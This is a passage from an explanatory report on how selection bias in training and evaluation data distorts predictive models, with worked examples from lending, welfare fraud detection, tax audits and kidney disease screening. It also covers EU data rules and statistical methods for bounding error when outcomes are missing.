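where *r* is the share of a group that the lender rejects and *e* is the model's average error for those people. Suppose the model underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points for rejected people in both groups, and the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The apparent gap is then off by −6 + 2, or −4 points. Equal errors don't cancel out when rejection rates differ.

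Their algorithm discourages decisions that make rejected people too different from those it has accepted before. In a simulated lending market, it kept the gap in acceptance rates among qualified applicants to 3 percentage points, compared with 30 to 41 points for methods that used only accepted applicants' outcomes. But the lender, which started with 1,000 units of money, averaged about 1,250 over the simulation, compared with about 1,625 under the other methods. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reached the target gap of 5 points.

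The theory requires positivity, meaning that everyone the policy might reject must have had some chance of acceptance. The researchers also tried a version that always rejected the least promising applicants. This breaks the condition, but the version still met the target in the lending simulation. All three test settings started from real data but used simple invented rules for how people's circumstances change.

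### Investigating some people at random

Investigators can get the missing evidence by choosing some cases at random, like the bank in the earlier example that lends to randomly chosen rejected applicants. Suppose a city gets 10,000 welfare applications. A model flags 700, and investigators find errors in 350 of them. The city then investigates a random 500 of the other 9,300 and finds errors in 10, or 2%. This suggests that the model missed about 186 errors and caught 65% of the total. Because the random sample turned up only 10 errors, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 80%.

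The lottery puts 490 people through an investigation although they did nothing wrong and nobody suspected them. They may have to hand over bank statements, and a delayed payment can be serious for someone with little money. But the lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance of selection, so it does not single out any group. Targeted investigations also burden many innocent people, and without random checks the agency can't tell whether it is choosing the right people or only confirming old suspicions.

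Whether it is justifiable to investigate people at random depends on what the investigation involves. Amsterdam's experts re-examined old applications without consequences for the applicants, which is easy to justify for a random sample. Stopping people's payments before asking them any questions, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, would be very hard to justify. Random selection also doesn't fix a subjective label, because investigators who are harsher on some groups will be harsher on randomly chosen members of those groups too.

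The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to measure how much tax people underreport. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used these audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, which estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though the agency doesn't collect data on race. The estimate is a range partly because the researchers had to infer race from names and places of residence. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

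Ordinary audits could not show whether Black claimants underreported more tax, because the IRS had chosen whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants of the credit to audit. They found that selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Minimizing the number of audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates, as did focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax.

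These goals can lead an agency to audit different people even when its predictions are correct. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of a $1,000 error, and another has a 50% chance of a $6,000 error. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits will choose the first, although its expected error is $800 and the second's is $3,000. The random audits helped show that the disparity depended on what the IRS was trying to find.

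### Universal Credit in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses random checks with one of its models. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance payment, and the model flags requests that may be fraudulent. DWP trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Staff review the requests rated high risk and a random sample of those rated low risk. They don't see the rating, so they are less likely to simply confirm it.

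DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that in 2024–25, staff found fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random comparison sample. DWP says this sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably DWP took the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results to the same effect, because the ratio could not have exceeded 2 if half the sample had been high-risk requests.

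The assessment also found differences between groups. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags on the two groups were about equally likely to be correct. DWP decided to keep using the model but retrain it. The accuracy comparisons cover only people the model flagged, so they don't show whose fraud it missed. The random sample of low-risk requests could help show this if it is large enough to split by group.

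Missing data also limited the assessment. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could examine, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

DWP is now testing a model that could have a wider reach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model identifies existing claims for review, and that DWP says staff will make all the decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these targeted case reviews check whether people are getting the right amount. They can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud.

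A month earlier, the government had said in a written answer to the UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true if a review doesn't count as a fraud investigation, even though it may lead to one.

Little is known about the new model's training data. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told an earlier parliamentary hearing that the AI system for these reviews would use details from historical cases, and admitted that it was biased. If those cases came from earlier targeted reviews, they would overrepresent the kinds of claims DWP already considered risky. Staff found an error in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*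 (2025), but that figure covers only claims selected for review.

DWP has a better source of data for testing the model. Every year it checks a statistical sample of benefit claims to estimate total fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. DWP could run the new model on the sampled claims and count how many of the incorrect ones the model would have missed.

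## Tracing how a dataset was selected before training on it

DWP can use its yearly sample of claims to test a model because it decided how to draw the sample. Developers who reuse other people's records usually have to reconstruct how those records were selected. They can do this before fitting any model, in five steps:

1. Name the target population, and the moment at which the model will make its prediction.
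2. List every gate between that population and the finished file. A gate is any point where a person, a measurement or an outcome can drop out.
3. For each gate, write down who or what decided, and on what information.
4. Draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, including the gates.
5. Mark which causes of selection are in the file.

Most of the answers to steps 2 and 3 are not in the data, so developers have to look for them in payment rules and software manuals, and ask the people who enter the records. Verheij and colleagues described the path of a blood-pressure reading, which developers can use as a list of gates for family practice.

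### An example with kidney disease

Suppose a health authority wants to find people with undiagnosed chronic kidney disease, which rarely causes early symptoms. It plans to use a model to decide which of its region's 10,000 adults to invite for a blood test. The developers train the model on a health insurer's membership list and paid claims. The inputs come from one year of claims, and the label is 1 if a kidney disease code appears in a paid claim the following year.

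| Gate | Who or what decides | Causes in the file | Causes not in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being insured | The person or an employer | Age | Income |
| Visiting a doctor | The patient | Age, diabetes | Symptoms, time off work |
| Having blood tested | The doctor | Age, diabetes | Swollen ankles, family history |
| Receiving a code | The doctor or a billing clerk | The doctor's specialty | The test result |
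| Having the claim paid | The insurer | Type of plan | Paperwork errors |
| Staying enrolled | The person, an employer or death | Age | Job loss, worsening health |

The diagram shows which gates depend on the outcome among people with the same inputs. Diabetes has one arrow to kidney disease, which it can cause, and another to blood testing, because doctors routinely check the kidneys of people with diabetes. This path does no harm if the model has diabetes as an input, since it cannot create a difference between people who all have diabetes. Another path runs from kidney disease to swollen ankles to blood testing. Claims don't mention ankles, so this path stays open, and sick people are more likely to be tested than well people with the same inputs. (An input can also open a path if it is a collider, so the diagram should include the causes of the inputs.)

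Early kidney disease probably doesn't affect whether someone has insurance, but poverty can both raise the risk of the disease and make insurance harder to afford. This also links insurance to the disease, unless the file includes income to adjust for. Visits depend on the disease once it is advanced enough to make people feel ill.

Coding depends most directly on the outcome. Doctors normally diagnose chronic kidney disease only if the abnormality lasts at least three months, so a patient who never returns for a second test may never get the code. Payment depends on the insurer's rules, but a rejected claim can remove a correct diagnosis from the file. Serious kidney disease can also end someone's enrolment if they lose their job or die. In the United States, kidney failure can qualify a person for Medicare, the public insurance program, before the usual age of 65.

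A person appears in the file only if they are insured and stay enrolled. The other four selection steps affect the label. For example, a member who never sees a doctor is still on the membership list, so the developers will count that person as healthy.

Suppose 1,000 of the adults have diabetes, and 300 of them (30%) also have kidney disease. Of the other 9,000 adults, 900 (10%) have kidney disease. The table shows how many people with kidney disease remain after each gate.

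| Sick people remaining | With diabetes | Without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the region | 300 | 900 |
| Insured | 240 | 720 |
| Visited a doctor | 216 | 480 |
| Had blood tested | 180 | 160 |
| Received a code | 120 | 80 |
| Had the claim paid | 108 | 72 |
| Stayed enrolled | 90 | 60 |

The file also contains sick people with no recorded diagnosis. If five-sixths of insured sick people stay enrolled, diagnosed or not, the file has 200 sick people with diabetes and 600 without. If 80% of well people are insured and 90% of those stay enrolled, it also has 504 well people with diabetes and 5,832 without. The recorded risks are then 90 out of 704 (13%) and 60 out of 6,432 (0.9%), so diabetes seems to multiply the risk by 14 when it multiplies it by 3.

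The two gates that remove people cause little of this error. Among everyone left in the file, the true risks are 28% and 9%, close to the region's 30% and 10%. Most of the error comes from labeling sick people as healthy, which happens to 55% of sick people with diabetes and 90% of those without it. The developers should therefore put more effort into finding out who gets tested and coded than into finding out who leaves the insurer.

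The model ranks the two groups correctly, but if the authority invites everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it will invite only people with diabetes, who account for 300 of the region's 1,200 cases.

The trace also reveals a problem with the plan. The region's 2,000 uninsured adults have no chance of being in the file, so positivity fails. They also have no claims to use as inputs. The authority must find another way to reach them or accept that its target population is the insurer's members.

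*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) argues for settling such questions before building anything. It criticizes checklists that ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, because they assume the model will be released. It favors asking whether a model is appropriate in that setting at all. In this case, the authority might do better to invite everyone over a certain age.

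### What documentation standards ask for

Several standards help with parts of this tracing. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are questionnaires in which a dataset's makers explain why they created it, whether it is a sample of something larger, how they chose the sample and what is missing. With repurposed data, the person filling in the datasheet may have assembled the file without knowing how doctors and clerks made the original records.

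RECORD, a 2015 guideline for studies that use routinely collected health data, comes closer to listing the steps that determined who ended up in the dataset. It asks researchers to give the codes they used to identify patients and to describe how they filtered people by data quality, availability and linkage. They should also discuss the implications of using data that were collected for purposes other than answering their research question.

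The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item reporting checklist for prediction models. Researchers who follow it report where their data came from, why they chose those data and how representative the data are.

A study can report all this clearly and still have used the wrong data. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for judging models, which reviewers use to examine the participants and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. They separately rate applicability, meaning whether the participants, inputs and outcome suit the use they have in mind. The kidney model would have an applicability problem in a region with many uninsured people, even if it worked perfectly for the insurer's members.

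Published studies usually name their data source but seldom account for who dropped out. In a 2022 review, Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 studies of medical machine-learning models against the original TRIPOD checklist. Of these, 98% fully reported their data source, but only about 4% fully reported the flow of participants, meaning how many people entered the study and how many had the outcome. Scoring was strict, and a study failed an item if it left out any required detail. The studies date from 2018 and 2019, so reporting may have improved since. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for repeating such checks with the newer checklist.

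### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Reporting guidelines are voluntary unless a journal or funder enforces them. The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, which requires developers to have data governance practices that cover how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection". These practices must also cover possible biases, gaps that would prevent compliance, and the developers' assumptions about what the data measure. The article specifically mentions biases in systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as can happen when predictive policing affects later arrest data.

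The datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Article 10 doesn't forbid training on data collected for another purpose or require developers to publish what they find.

The clause on original purpose has a narrow aim. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents openness about the original purpose as a way to help developers comply with data protection law, and discusses the data's statistical properties separately. The clause also covers only personal data. If the insurer truly anonymized its claims, the clause would no longer apply, even though the gates would have distorted the data just as much. The developers would still have to consider the data's origin and how the insurer collected it.

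Article 10 does not apply yet. Under the amendments in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

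The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for deciding whether a dataset is representative enough.

The amendments also widened a narrow permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This could help with tracing, because developers need to know which group people belong to in order to check whether a gate treats the groups differently.

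### Labels for European health data

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation available on EUR-Lex, will give researchers and companies a common route to health records across the EU. National bodies will publish catalogues that describe each dataset's source, scope, main characteristics and access conditions. Datasets collected and processed with public funding must carry a quality and utility label; the label is optional for other datasets. If a national body finds that a dataset falls short of its label, it must revoke the label.

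Some parts of the label match gates in the kidney example. Population coverage would show that the file leaves out the uninsured, and the average time a person appears in the dataset would hint at how many leave. The label also covers completeness and whether the data holder has a process for examining bias. But it doesn't require the holder to explain why doctors tested some patients and not others, and this selective testing caused much of the error in the example.

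The required catalogue description doesn't explicitly include the original purpose either, although the metadata model in HealthData@EU Pilot's *Deliverable 6.2* had a field for it. Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces the reasoning behind a September 2026 regulation on these descriptions. Data holders must check the descriptions at least once a year and use HealthDCAT-AP, a format the European Commission developed so that computers can search and combine the catalogues.

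EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* gives 26 March 2027 as the general start date, with some parts starting on 26 March 2029. Most of the rules on reusing records start on the later date.

### Permission to reuse data is not evidence that it fits

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Scientific research and statistics don't count as incompatible if they have suitable safeguards. For other uses, unless the person consents or a law allows the reuse, the organization must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards.

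This test decides whether reuse is permitted, and mainly protects the people whose data are in the file. Whether the data are statistically fit for the new use depends just as much on the people who are missing. If every member of the insurer consented to the kidney project, the reuse could be lawful, but the file would still show a risk of 0.9% for people whose true risk is 10%.

A dataset can also be well selected but off limits for a new use. Suppose a university tests the blood of 5,000 randomly chosen adults for a study of lead exposure, nearly all of those chosen take part, and the university promises to use the results for nothing else. If the tests included kidney function, the results would be far better training data than insurance claims. Using them to decide whom an insurer should accept would break the promise and probably the law.

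Permission rules can also affect whose records enter a dataset. The European Health Data Space lets people opt out of having their records reused, and sick people may opt out more or less often than well people with the same model inputs. The resulting error may be small when few people refuse, as in the Taiwanese survey where about 88% agreed to data linkage, but developers can't assume that agreement will be as high in every country.

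### Selection that nobody recorded

A sceptic might object that documentation fails where it is most needed, because it cannot reveal causes that nobody wrote down. Even a flawless datasheet for the kidney claims would not show which patients had swollen ankles.

Even deliberate choices can be hard to recover. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its creators mixed samples from US Census Bureau employees and high school students, but the exact procedure was lost. Two researchers reconstructed it about twenty years later by matching the images to the original sources. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people (grooms, baseball players and scuba divers). An interest in telling similar categories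 apart partly explains the number of dog breeds, but the reasons for the exact selection remain unclear.

The MNIST reconstruction worked because the original images still existed. If a doctor decides against a blood test and writes nothing down, later researchers have no record from which to reconstruct that decision.

A trace can still be useful when it ends in "unknown", even though the objection is right about what documents can recover. If the kidney developers learn that nobody recorded why doctors ordered tests, they know they cannot assume that sick and well people with the same model inputs were equally likely to be tested. They can look for outside data, or work out how much the unknown reasons could change the results, before anyone relies on the model.

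They could also ask for better records in future, but these would take more work to produce. CPME, which represents European doctors, objected to an earlier draft of the September regulation in its *Feedback on Commission Implementing Regulation laying down the minimum metadata elements* (2026). It argued that doctors keep records to diagnose and treat patients, and that describing datasets for others takes time away from care. It wanted software makers to automate the descriptions, and governments to exempt individuals and very small practices as a general rule. The final recitals do not include that exemption.

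Software can count how many patients lack a blood test, but the reason a doctor didn't order one is missing unless the doctor enters it. Asking for a reason at every visit would add a lot of work for doctors. The health authority could instead ask doctors about a few hundred randomly chosen visits, some with a test and some without, while they still remember them.

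## Detecting selection and bounding its effect

Suppose a developer has traced a dataset and learned that nobody recorded why doctors tested some patients and not others. The developer might hope that the data will at least show whether the unrecorded reasons matter. They can't, for the following reasons:

1. The file shows people's inputs, whose outcomes are known, and what those outcomes were.
2. The rate of the outcome in the population also depends on people whose outcomes are unknown.
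3. Whatever the rate among those people, the file would look the same.
4. Any calculation that uses only the file therefore gives the same answer whether that rate is low or high.

Measuring accuracy on held-out records is a calculation of this kind. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't help either. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) notes that even unlimited sampling would reveal only the distribution of the observed data.

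Many statistical corrections assume that data are missing at random, which here means that people with the same inputs have the same risk whether or not their outcomes are known. Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that for every model in which this assumption fails, another model in which it holds fits the observed data equally well. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) explains that a researcher can sometimes tell the two models apart by assuming a particular mathematical form for the data, but then can't test whether that form is right.

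### Manski's worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski showed that data with missing outcomes can still limit the possible answers. If 60% of cases have known outcomes and 10% of those are positive, known positives make up 6% of the population. The other 40% could all be negative or all be positive, so the population rate lies between 6% and 46%. The width of this range always equals the share of cases with unknown outcomes.

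The same method works for any quantity with a known minimum and maximum, as the formulas in *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) show. In the earlier example of Dutch blood-pressure records, doctors measured 280 of 1,000 adults and found an average of about 139. If every unmeasured person's reading would have been between 90 and 200, the average for all 1,000 adults could be anywhere from 104 to 183, a range that includes the true average of 129.

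Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that 67.1% of households responded to the main US employment survey in July 2025 and fewer than 2% of people respond to many recent US election polls. For a yes/no question, the worst-case range would be about 33 percentage points wide for the employment survey and more than 98 points wide for the polls. Surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow either range.

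Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing cases can do that. Dominitz and Manski stress that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Filling in missing outcomes with plausible values doesn't avoid the trade-off, because choosing those values also requires an assumption.

### How tests on labelled patients mislead

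Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated what happens when an evaluator sees outcomes for only some patients. They created 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's true risk exactly, then hid outcomes in five ways.

| Whose outcomes the evaluator sees | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who are positive | Predicted risks seem |
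|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are hard to predict | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are easy to predict | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| All negatives, half of positives | 0.84 | 61% | Too high |
| All positives, half of negatives | 0.84 | 86% | Too low |

Selection that depended on the inputs distorted the AUROC but not calibration, while selection that depended on the outcome distorted calibration but not the AUROC. An evaluator who checked only one measure could therefore miss the problem. Even checking both isn't enough, because a model trained on the selected patients would learn the distorted risks and so seem well calibrated.

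Weighting each visible patient by one divided by their chance of being visible recovered the right figures in all five cases. But Corbin and colleagues had set those chances themselves, and a hospital would usually have to estimate them.

They also showed how a useful model can seem to deteriorate. They trained models on Stanford records to predict the results of three blood tests, and simulated an alert advising doctors to skip a test when the model was confident of its result. If doctors follow the advice, the easy cases have no results. The AUROC measured on the remaining tests is then up to 20% too low, which might lead a hospital to abandon a model that was working.

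The proposed solution is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, each test that goes ahead as a result counts as 20 tests. This recovered the true AUROC in the simulation, though the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank. Using alerts that doctors override instead would be less reliable, because doctors may override them for reasons that aren't in the record.

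### What outside information can reveal

The easiest outside check is to compare the file's inputs with a census or registry, as researchers did with UK Biobank. This can show that some kinds of people are missing, but it can't detect selection that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged. In the earlier example, the file had 180 of the 1,000 people in group A. If it had also included 18% of group B, it would have had 180 people from each group. The proportions would match the census, yet the risk in group A would still appear to be 50% instead of 10%.

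With individual records from the target population, a developer can train a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the file or the population. This can find unusual combinations of inputs that comparing each input separately would miss. For example, a file might have the right proportions of men and young people but too few young women. An AUROC close to 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sources. The AUROC would be 0.5 in the example with 180 people from each group, because the classifier uses only the inputs. Neither check can detect selection on an unrecorded cause of the outcome if that selection leaves the mix of inputs unchanged.

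A finding of unrepresentative inputs isn't proof that the predictions are wrong, either, because covariate shift alone leaves the risk at each input unchanged.

Negative controls are associations that researchers know to be absent in the population. If one shows up in the data, something has gone wrong, as when sex appeared to be heritable in UK Biobank. The cause may be selection, but it may also be confounding or measurement error. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that risk estimates are correct.

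Suppose the hospital in the earlier example of diabetes and inflamed gallbladders admits 4% of people with neither condition, 12% of those with one and 36% of those with both. Then 25% of inpatients have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. The two diseases are unrelated in the hospital, just as they are outside it, but the risk of an inflamed gallbladder is 25% instead of 10%.

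Differences between decision-makers can reveal selection on factors the file omits. In the earlier example of two judges with randomly assigned cases, 20% of the defendants released by the lenient judge missed their trial (180 of 900), compared with 16% for the strict judge (112 of 700). If release had been unrelated to risk, the two rates should have been about the same. The gap is about twice its standard error, which is some evidence that the judges responded to risk. To learn whether they also used unrecorded information, a researcher would make the same comparison among defendants with the same recorded inputs.

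This test fails if the judges make the same choices. If both release mainly defendants who have a relative in court, the defendants they release will miss trial at the same low rate, and the comparison will show nothing wrong.

Worst-case ranges offer another check. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 randomly assigned patients. One finds a disease in 300, and the other tests 900 and finds it in 100. The first doctor's results imply a rate of at least 30%, and the second's imply at most 20%. With numbers this large, chance can't explain the contradiction, so either the assignment wasn't random or the doctors diagnose the disease differently. If the ranges overlap, the true rate lies in the overlap. Chen and colleagues adapt a 1994 result by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl to this setting to get the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

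Later outcomes among people outside the labelled sample provide more direct evidence. In the electrocardiogram study, they revealed the reversed rankings of untested emergency patients. Rambachan and colleagues mention a similar source for lenders, applicants' default records on other credit products. But a rejected applicant who can't borrow anywhere has no such record, and someone who defaults on a credit card might have repaid a mortgage.

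### An upper bound on a model's error

Detecting selection doesn't show how much worse a model will perform in the target population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) derives an upper limit on a model's average loss in that population, measured by cross-entropy or a similar score.

The method requires individual records from the target population for at least one cause of selection, such as age or income. For the other variables, it needs only the population's mean and variance, which registries and censuses often publish. The training data must include every variable that causes selection.

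The bound relies on three assumptions:

- Among people who share all the causes of selection, being in the file is unrelated to the other inputs and the outcome.
- Positivity holds for every combination of characteristics in the target population.
- The penalty is never negative.

The bound is then

average penalty in the target population ≤ average over the file of (*w* × φ × penalty)

The weight *w* corrects for the causes of selection that are recorded for individuals in both the file and the target population. A person's weight is the share of the target population that has the same values of those causes as that person, divided by the share of the file that does. If half of the target population has a low income but only a fifth of the file does, *w* is 2.5 for people with low incomes and 0.625 for everyone else.

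The factor φ allows for the worst case on the remaining causes of selection. Suppose disability also affects selection, and the developer knows how common it is in the target population overall but not among people with low incomes. In the file, a quarter of low-income people are disabled. The disease affects 30% of them and 10% of other low-income people, or 15% of the low-income group overall. For a sick person, φ is the higher of the two rates divided by the overall rate, 30/15 or 2. For a well person, φ uses the rates of being well instead, which gives 90/85, or about 1.06.

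If the model predicts a 15% risk for everyone with a low income, its Brier score for them is about 0.128 in the file, and φ raises this to a bound of 0.237. Even if all low-income people in the target population were disabled, the score would be 0.233. The bound is slightly higher because it takes the worst case separately for sick and well people, though no single population could be the worst for both.

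The proof uses the same idea. By the first assumption, disabled and non-disabled people with low incomes each have the same mix of inputs and outcomes in the file as in the target population. The mix among all low-income people in the target population is an average of these two mixes, and an average can't be higher than its largest component. Because penalties are never negative, replacing the average with the largest component can't lower the total.

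Developers often don't know which other variables affected selection, so Liu and colleagues provide a method to nominate them. It assumes that a weighted sum of the known causes and the candidate variables determines each person's chance of selection. It then looks for coefficients that make the file match the target population's published statistics when each person is weighted by one divided by their chance of selection. The method repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the file and nominates the variables whose coefficients clearly differ from zero. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed causes more than false nominations, it scored 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on health data.

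The health data came from All of Us, a US research program. Liu and colleagues treated 255,612 of its participants as the target population and drew biased samples from them, using variables such as income and insurance. They then trained models to predict diagnoses and compared the bound with the true penalty. The table shows results for their more complex selection rule.

| Method | Average error, synthetic | High enough, synthetic | Average error, All of Us | High enough, All of Us |
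|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bound, with nominated causes | +0.06 | 90% | +0.06 | 97% |
| Weighting by known causes only | −0.03 | 29% | −0.01 | 82% |
| Weighting to match population averages | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 79% |

"High enough" means at least as high as the true penalty, allowing for a tiny shortfall. The bound does best by this standard, but the other methods estimate the penalty itself, so even a good estimate would often be slightly too low. On average, their estimates were closer to the true penalty. Liu and colleagues tested only cases where selection had raised the penalty by at least 0.03, and the bound typically exceeded the true penalty by twice that minimum, so it is more useful for warning of a possible penalty than for predicting its size.

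They also tested real selection, using the Boston hospital records in MIMIC-IV as the file and All of Us as the target population. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true penalty and much better than the alternatives. For a third model, which predicted death within eight hours, the bound suggested worse performance in the wider population. This fits earlier research, but they couldn't check the figure because their All of Us data lacked that outcome. All of Us is an imperfect stand-in for the US population, since its participants are volunteers and the study required them to have linked medical records.

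### When the bound's assumptions fail

The bound doesn't cover causes of selection that the file omits. In the earlier example, 60% of cases have known outcomes and 10% of those are positive. If 30% of the other cases are positive, the population rate is 18%. A model that predicts 10% for everyone then has a Brier score of 0.09 on the known cases and about 0.15 on the whole population. If everyone also has the same recorded characteristics, nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups, so *w* and φ both equal 1 and the calculated upper bound is 0.09, which is below the population score.

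The bound can also be too low when the file is missing a whole group of people, such as uninsured patients, because no weight can make up for them. Small samples cause a similar problem, because rare combinations of characteristics may be missing by chance. Continuous measurements are harder to handle than categories. When the causes of selection followed bell curves in the simulations, the bound was too low about as often as with the other methods.

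Liu and colleagues suggest three checks. The first compares the distribution of estimated selection chances in the file with that in the target population. The second measures how unequal the weights are, since a few very large weights suggest that some kinds of people are nearly absent from the file. The third splits the file into groups by estimated chance of selection and tests whether relationships learned in one group hold in the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't prove the assumptions. The third check uses only people in the file, so it can miss a difference between them and everyone else.

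### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the unseen cases would have to differ from the seen ones to change a conclusion. One common approach assumes that, among people with the same inputs, the odds of the outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between those whose outcomes are known and those whose outcomes are unknown. If Γ is 2, the odds among the unknown cases are between half and twice the odds among the known ones.

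The table applies this to the example in which 60% of cases have known outcomes and 10% of those are positive.

| Γ | Possible rate among unknown cases | Possible rate in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% to 18% | 8% to 13% |
| 4 | 3% to 31% | 7% to 18% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 6% to 46% |

Setting Γ to 1 assumes that the data are missing at random, and removing the limit on Γ gives Manski's range. Suppose a health authority would start a screening program if the population rate were above 15%. For the population rate to pass that threshold, the rate among the unknown cases would have to exceed 22.5%, which requires a Γ of about 2.6. The authority can then ask whether a difference that large is plausible.

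Rambachan and colleagues calculate a similar breakdown point for a credit score, using personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignore unrecorded differences between applicants who got loans and those who did not, the score seems more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculate how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap to disappear across all applications. They limit the difference in rates instead of the ratio of odds, and show how to derive the limits from a proxy outcome or from random assignment to decision-makers.

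Researchers can't determine the right value of Γ from the file. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes two ways to choose one. Experts can estimate a plausible range for the rate among the unknown cases. For example, if the known rate is 10% and they think the unknown rate is between 5% and 20%, Γ should be 2.25. Or researchers can find out the outcomes of a random sample of the unknown cases.

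A limit on odds can also fail when none of the known cases in a group are positive. Their odds are then zero, and multiplying zero by any Γ still gives zero, so the analysis will conclude that none of the unknown cases are positive either. This conclusion could be badly wrong if doctors rarely test that group.

### Bounding the largest errors

A model with a low average loss can still make very large errors, which may be concentrated among people whose outcomes are unknown. Mansouri extends sensitivity analysis to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst-predicted people, such as the worst 5%.

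Without a limit on the hidden outcomes, the records may not show which of two models is better by this measure. Suppose outcomes are known for 25% of people, and half of those are positive. One model predicts "negative" for everyone and the other predicts "positive", so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the population, which is a quarter of its worst-predicted half. The second is wrong about everyone in its worst-predicted half. If the hidden outcomes are all positive, the results are reversed.

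Given a value of Γ, Mansouri derives the exact range of possible tail losses and widens it to allow for sampling error. The resulting certificate can establish that a model's tail loss is below a chosen limit, or below another model's, provided that Γ is large enough and the statistical assumptions hold. In simulations with Γ set to 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the certified range from 0.61 to 0.15. About 0.09 of the remaining width came from the hidden outcomes, so adding more cases would not remove it.

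Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 loan applications to the US lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. Among those loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest average Brier score for the worst-predicted 5% (0.66). When Mansouri estimated the results for all applicants, assuming a Γ of 1, the same model had the highest score (0.81) and a gradient boosting model had the lowest (0.73). The estimates involve a lot of extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 had received a loan.

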